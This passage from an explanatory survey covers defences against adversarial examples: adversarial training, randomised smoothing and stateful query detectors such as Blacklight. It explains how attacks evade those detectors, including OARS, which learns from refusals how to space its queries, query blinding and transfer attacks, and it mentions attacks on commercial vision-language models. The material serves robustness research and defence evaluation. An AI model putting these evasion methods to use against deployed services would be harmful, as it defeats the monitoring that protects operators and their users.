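Later adversarially trained models did much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 on RobustBench. Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 model keeps 75.28% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the best ImageNet model keeps 62.12% at 4/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss recent work.

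Robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. The best robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from different network designs. When Bunzel compared only robust and ordinary models of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten, and 8.5 on ImageNet.

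Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to large changes in a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard and argues that developers should check several kinds of change together, because testing one kind hides the worst failures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, and concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

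### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, so no future attack within that limit can break it. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier $f$. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

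Suppose the classifier gives the winning label with probability $p$ under this noise. If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still largely overlaps the old one, so $p$ cannot fall suddenly. In the worst case it falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is safe as long as this stays above one half, which gives a certified radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

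With $\sigma=0.25$ on a colour scale from 0 to 1 and $p=0.9$, the guarantee covers changes within a radius of 0.32, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. Spread evenly over a 32×32 image, this allows about 1.5 colour steps per value, and over a 224×224 image only a fifth of a step. The usual attack budget of eight steps per value is far larger. More noise would increase the radius but make the picture harder to classify.

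*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that the model both labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius. This share falls quickly as the radius grows. For one earlier method on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists certified accuracy of 69.8% at a radius of 0.5, 43.7% at 2.0 and 29.2% at 3.0, with the radius measured as the sum of all changes. Even a radius of 3.0 would let an attacker change only about 96 of the image's 3,072 values by eight steps each.

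Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the defender estimates it from samples. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that this takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image and leaves a small risk, usually below 0.1%, of wrongly certifying an image. More samples bring diminishing returns. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can certify a radius of about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence, and with 10,000 copies about 0.80. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a formula and is almost ten times faster. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's scores can change, so its guarantee doesn't depend on chance.

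A certificate also applies only to the image it was computed for, so a certified accuracy of 60% on a test set is only an estimate of the certified accuracy on new images.

### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

Companies can object that their attackers have no access to the parameters and cannot compute a gradient through the defence. The tests on production cars partly support this objection, since the attack failed in 28 of 30 combinations of printed pattern and car. Carlini and colleagues accept that the right test depends on its purpose. Protecting one spam filter from outsiders calls for a different evaluation from measuring the worst case for a self-driving car. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep the parameters secret, but say that for a test to be convincing, the defender should at least reveal the architecture and training method and allow queries.

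A defence that stops an attacker who knows everything also stops one who knows less, but a defence that fails against the first may still stop the second. A company that relies on secrecy therefore needs separate evidence that outsiders fail. Obstructed gradients are unlikely to provide it, because outsiders never had the defended model's gradient and use a surrogate or queries instead. The re-tests show that this can be enough. The defence that raises the network's confidence had a reported accuracy of 79.2%, but an attack that used only labels reduced this to 66.6% within 10,000 queries per image, the same accuracy as the network without the defence.

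Attackers can also discover what a system keeps secret. About 50 queries can be enough to reveal how a system shrinks images. Frequent updates made Proofpoint's spam rules easy to replace, which is one of the two conditions for a good secret, but the rules failed the other because leaked scores let outsiders copy the filter.

The perturbation budget may be a more serious limitation for products than the attacker's knowledge. Posters that imitate road signs, inaudible voice commands and pictures that change when shrunk all fall outside the small changes that adversarial training and certificates cover. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that resists small changes may not resist realistic attacks, but they defend the restricted test on the grounds that a model that fails it will almost certainly also fail in more realistic conditions.

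Even a defence that works may do more harm than good. On average, adversarial training lowers the ordinary accuracy of the ImageNet models that Bunzel analysed by 8.5 points. The trained models are 46.7% accurate under attack, while an undefended model would get almost every input wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm only when attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 550.

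## Defences that watch for suspicious queries

The re-tested defences judge each input by itself, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can also look at earlier inputs. A query-based attack usually sends hundreds or thousands of slight variations of one picture, which few ordinary customers do. A stateful defence records past queries and acts when a new one is too similar to an old one. It does not have to decide whether any single picture is adversarial, which earlier detectors have often failed to do.

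### Fingerprints, stores and responses

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that these defences share. For each query, the service computes a fingerprint, a short summary of the picture that should change little when the picture changes little. It compares the fingerprint with those it has already stored, and stores the new one. If it finds a close match, it refuses the query or bans the account. Otherwise it passes the picture to the model and returns the answer.

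Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind for adversarial examples. Its fingerprint is a list of 256 numbers from a neural network $E$, which they trained to give similar-looking pictures similar numbers. Comparing pixels directly would be easier to evade, because a slight rotation changes many pixel values at once. For a new query $x$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar earlier queries from the same account, $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and computes

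$$d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert_2$$

If this average distance is too small, the service cancels the account. The researchers set $k$ to 50 so that a customer who uploads the same photograph twice does not trigger an alarm, but this also lets an attacker make about 50 queries per account before the service can detect the attack.

In tests of the detector on CIFAR-10, attackers saw only the model's labels. The Boundary Attack, which follows the decision boundary, always succeeded, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. An attack that estimates gradients needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries because the detector clears the account's history after each alarm. The detector therefore raises the cost of an attack without preventing it, and that cost depends on the price of a new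 account.

### Blacklight

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can easily create fake accounts, so its detector keeps one store of query fingerprints for all accounts and refuses every query that matches an earlier one. The fingerprints must therefore be very quick to compare.

Blacklight rounds the picture's colour values coarsely, so that very small changes often disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the picture and hashes each window's contents. A 32×32 colour picture gives 3,053 overlapping windows, and Blacklight keeps only the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Hashes behave like random numbers, so this amounts to a random sample of windows, but the same picture always produces the same sample. Similar pictures have many windows in common, so they share many of their 50 hashes. The service mixes a secret value into the hashes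 to prevent attackers from computing fingerprints themselves.

| | Per-account detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 256 numbers from a neural network | 50 hashes |
| Store | One for each account | One for all accounts |
| Similarity test | Average distance to the 50 closest queries | More than 25 hashes shared with any one query |
| Response | Cancels the account | Refuses the query |
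| Share of attack queries detected | 1.0–1.8% | 68.8–99.6% |
| Attack success rate | 78–100% | 0% |

*Source: Li and colleagues for the last two rows, which cover five attacks on CIFAR-10 by someone who carries on after being detected.*

The five attacks also failed on the three other image tasks the researchers tried, including ImageNet, with a limit of 100,000 queries each. Blacklight usually detected an attack by its seventh query. On the handwritten-digit task, four of the five attacks failed more than half the time even without Blacklight, so their 0% success rate there is weaker evidence that Blacklight works.

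A service cannot store fingerprints forever, so an attacker could stop after each refusal and resume once the service clears them. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed 1,092 of these pauses on average. If the service cleared its store once a day, HopSkipJump would take about three years to produce one adversarial example, and the slowest attack would take 180 years. These estimates assume that the attacker runs an existing attack unchanged and accepts roughly one useful answer a day.

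### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues expected attackers to disguise their queries, and called this query blinding. The attacker sends an altered version of a picture $x$, perhaps rotated or brightened, instead of $x$ itself, and treats the model's answer as an estimate of its answer for $x$. The researchers also trained a network to redraw pictures so that their pixels changed a lot but their labels usually did not.

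Brightness changes worked best among the simple disguises. With them, the gradient-estimating attack succeeded 55% of the time and set off 264 alarms on average. The redrawing network raised the success rate to 76% and cut the average to 97 alarms. The trained fingerprint caught the redrawn pictures more often than a simpler detector that compared pixels directly, which would have raised only 12 alarms. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, an attacker who waited for the stored queries to expire after each of the 97 alarms would need more than a year. If it kept each account's last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could push out the old ones with unrelated pictures, at a cost of about $1,500 per adversarial example.

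Blinding can interfere with the attack itself. Many query-based attacks measure small differences between the model's answers to neighbouring pictures, and a random rotation can change an answer by more than those differences. A gentler disguise preserves them but may leave the fingerprint almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues tried noise, shifts, rotation and zoom against Blacklight and report that it detected every attack that succeeded. However, they counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged even one query, so they did not measure how many attacks would fail once Blacklight refused the flagged queries. Feng and colleagues measured this with a combination of rotation, shifting and zoom. Almost all of these attacks failed, but the Square Attack succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 pictures, 25% of ImageNet pictures and 14% of pictures of celebrities' faces. Its successful runs took two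 queries on average, which leaves a detector hardly any earlier queries to compare.

### How OARS learns from refusals

Feng and colleagues designed an attack called OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling) that, unlike blinding, uses the detector's responses. The service refuses queries that are too close to earlier ones, so each refusal or answer helps the attacker work out how far apart to space the queries.

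In the first stage, the attacker looks for the smallest distance from the original picture at which the service usually accepts altered copies, because queries further apart give a less accurate estimate of the gradient. The attacker sends a small batch of copies, all about the same distance from the original, and counts the refusals. If the service refuses too many, the attacker tries a larger distance, and otherwise a smaller one. Each round halves the range of distances, so ten rounds narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

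In the second stage, the attacker runs an ordinary query-based attack at that distance. Whenever the service refuses a query, the attacker draws another at random and continues. The same procedure can set the size of the attack's steps and how finely it searches for the decision boundary.

OARS is an adaptive attack because it was built to get past stateful defences, but the attacker does not need to know which one the service uses. The detector stays on throughout, and the query counts include the first stage.

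Chen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that an account ban gives an attacker information. They calculated that an attacker could learn at most about 5.6 bits per cancelled account, and expected that learning how the fingerprint network works would take thousands of accounts. OARS avoids this work because it needs only a few distances, not a copy of the network. Blacklight also made the information easier to get. It refuses queries instead of banning accounts, which solved the problem of fake accounts but let an attacker make each measurement with one query, without losing an account.

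Pictures within the perturbation budget can have different fingerprints, although Li and colleagues had argued that evasion was close to impossible because the budget forces an attacker's queries to resemble one another. The budget in these tests let each colour value change by almost 13 steps out of 255, and Blacklight rounds values into bins 50 steps wide. A change of 13 steps moves a value into a different bin about a quarter of the time, and one such move changes a window's hash. If the values moved independently, only about 0.3% of the 20-value windows would keep the same hash. More would in real pictures, where neighbouring values often move together, but the attacker could still avoid a match.

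### Six attacks on four defences

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six published attacks. The table shows the results against Blacklight, with average query counts for the successful runs. Without OARS, all six attacks had a 0% success rate on both datasets.

| Attack | What the attacker sees and wants | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores, a chosen label | 99% (1,540 queries) | 100% (10,551) |
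| Square | Scores, any wrong label | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Labels, a chosen label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Labels, a chosen label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Labels, any wrong label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Labels, any wrong label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

*Source: Feng and colleagues, with 100 pictures for each result.*

Blacklight's estimate of three years was based on the HopSkipJump attack. With OARS, HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of CIFAR-10 images after an average of 1,615 queries, which would take 27 minutes at one query a second.

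The paper's summary reports that success rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, but this describes only the best attack on each defence. Attacks that saw only labels and aimed for a particular wrong answer still failed on half the ImageNet pictures. Both stages of OARS mattered for NES, which stayed at 0% on Blacklight when it could replace refused queries but not adjust its spacing. SurFree, which searches random directions without estimating a gradient, reached 79% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet just by replacing refused queries.

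The results were similar for PIHA, which fingerprints a picture's colours and local texture. The best attack on it succeeded on 99% to 100% of pictures in each dataset. Five of the six attacks on a detector for malware on industrial devices succeeded at least 97% of the time. But this detector was already weak, since SurFree succeeded against it 91% of the time without OARS.

Attackers did not need OARS to beat the fourth defence, the per-account detector. Ordinary attacks spread over 2 to 21 accounts succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. In the original tests, attackers needed at least 82 accounts, partly because they saw only labels and most of them were trying to force a particular label. Attacks have also become more efficient. SurFree needed only 146 queries, so a detector that waits for 50 similar queries on one account does little to stop it.

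The extra queries needed to evade a defence cost little. On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries without a defence and about 1,500 when it uses OARS to evade Blacklight. The difference costs less than a dollar at the prices of commercial image services. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

The researchers also tried to repair the defences. Combining Blacklight with PIHA still left attack success rates of 63% to 95%. When they replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with PHash or Facebook's PDQ, two established methods for recognising copies of a picture, the NES attack succeeded 99% and 96% of the time, respectively. In a small test on text, Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%, and a version of OARS brought it back to 78%. That version altered a fifth of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

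### False alarms

A service could refuse any query that even loosely resembles an earlier one. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter in this way, the share of ordinary pictures it refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. For a service that receives a million ordinary pictures a day, that would mean 9,000 wrong refusals instead of 2,000. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

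Those rates come from large collections of mostly unrelated photographs. Real customers take several shots of the same object, upload edited versions and send successive frames of a video. A fixed security camera might send almost identical pictures all day, and a strict detector would refuse nearly all of them. The service could exempt customers with security cameras, but an attacker could then pose as one.

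Accidental matches also become more likely as a shared store fills up. If any two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a new picture has about a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of a million stored fingerprints, and about a 1% chance with ten million. Clearing the store often keeps the chance low but helps attackers who are willing to wait.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how well such a detector can do. The attacker adds random noise $\delta$ to a picture. Let $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ be the probability that two ordinary pictures match, and $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ the probability that the noisy picture matches the original. With $M$ for the average distance between ordinary pictures, the limit is equivalent to

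$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le\Pr\left[\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right]$$

The constants $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the fingerprint stretches the distance between two pictures. Reducing false alarms shrinks the fraction on the right, which lowers the highest possible detection rate. Larger noise also lowers that rate.

The formula gives the direction of the trade-off but little indication of its size. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% changes the fraction by less than 1%. The limit also stays close to 100% unless the attacker's noise is at least about as large as the average distance between unrelated pictures, and an attacker with a small perturbation budget uses far less noise than that. The proof assumes that fingerprints change smoothly, but hashes do not.

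In the same paper's experiments, Blacklight and PIHA settings that caught more attack queries also refused more ordinary pictures. Larger noise made this trade-off worse for the defender, but it also gave the attacker a direction that raised the model's loss by less. So even a detector that an attacker can evade makes the attack less efficient.

### Defences that adapt in return

OARS works only if the attacker can tell when the service has refused a query. A service could hide its refusals by returning random labels instead. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker could still recognise random labels by studying how they vary. They add that an honest customer who sends the same picture twice could get a wrong answer, and that an attacker could obtain a mistake on an unaltered picture just by repeating it.

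Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, argue that fixed attacks and fixed defences both give misleading test results. Their attacker adjusts its step sizes and its disguises together during the attack. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. Their defender learns in the same way when and how to respond, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.

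They report that their attack gets past Blacklight without relying on refusals, which OARS needs, so hiding refusals would not be enough to protect Blacklight. They also present a new stateful defence that fully withstood OARS in their tests. OARS is only one attack, and it depends on refusals, so the result does not show how the defence would fare against an attacker who had studied it. They expect attackers that adjust during an attack to get past any active defence that does not adjust too.

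Such a contest also makes a failed attack harder to interpret, because the attacker may simply not have learned for long enough.

### Attacks with few or no queries

A transfer attack that sends only the finished image leaves these detectors no earlier queries to compare it with. M-Attack, for example, fools commercial vision-language models without querying them first. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both say their detectors cannot stop such attacks, and propose adding adversarial training on examples made using several other models.

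In the 2019 tests, this training reduced the success of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. The trained model mislabelled 14.6% of unaltered pictures, up from 7.8%, so the attack seems to have caused almost no additional errors. But transfer attacks have improved greatly since then, and these figures do not show how well the combination would work against current ones.

An attacker can also leave a detector far fewer queries to compare by trying a transferred example first and sending queries only if it fails. The task is even easier for an attacker who does not care which picture the model gets wrong. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so such an attacker could expect a mistake after about 13 ordinary pictures.

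Stateful detection may be more useful against model extraction, which usually takes many more queries. Hooda and colleagues cite SEAT, a detector that forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Needing more accounts makes extraction harder only if accounts are hard to obtain.

### Commercial services

Feng and colleagues tested four defences, all of them research designs, on public datasets. They took only the prices from commercial services, so their results do not show whether any company monitors its customers' queries in this way.

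Attacks on real services give some indirect evidence of how companies handle suspicious queries. One version of VISTA sent GPT-5, Gemini and Claude more than a hundred near-copies of each picture, and Devil's Whisper sent each speech service many recordings of the same ten commands. Both attacks worked, so the companies did not refuse enough of these queries to stop them, though they may have logged the queries or reviewed them later.

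Refusing near-copies would also be less suitable for a vision-language model than for a classifier, because people often ask several questions about one photograph, crop it to show a detail, or upload a clearer version when the first answer is poor. A detector that compares only the images would treat all of these as suspicious.
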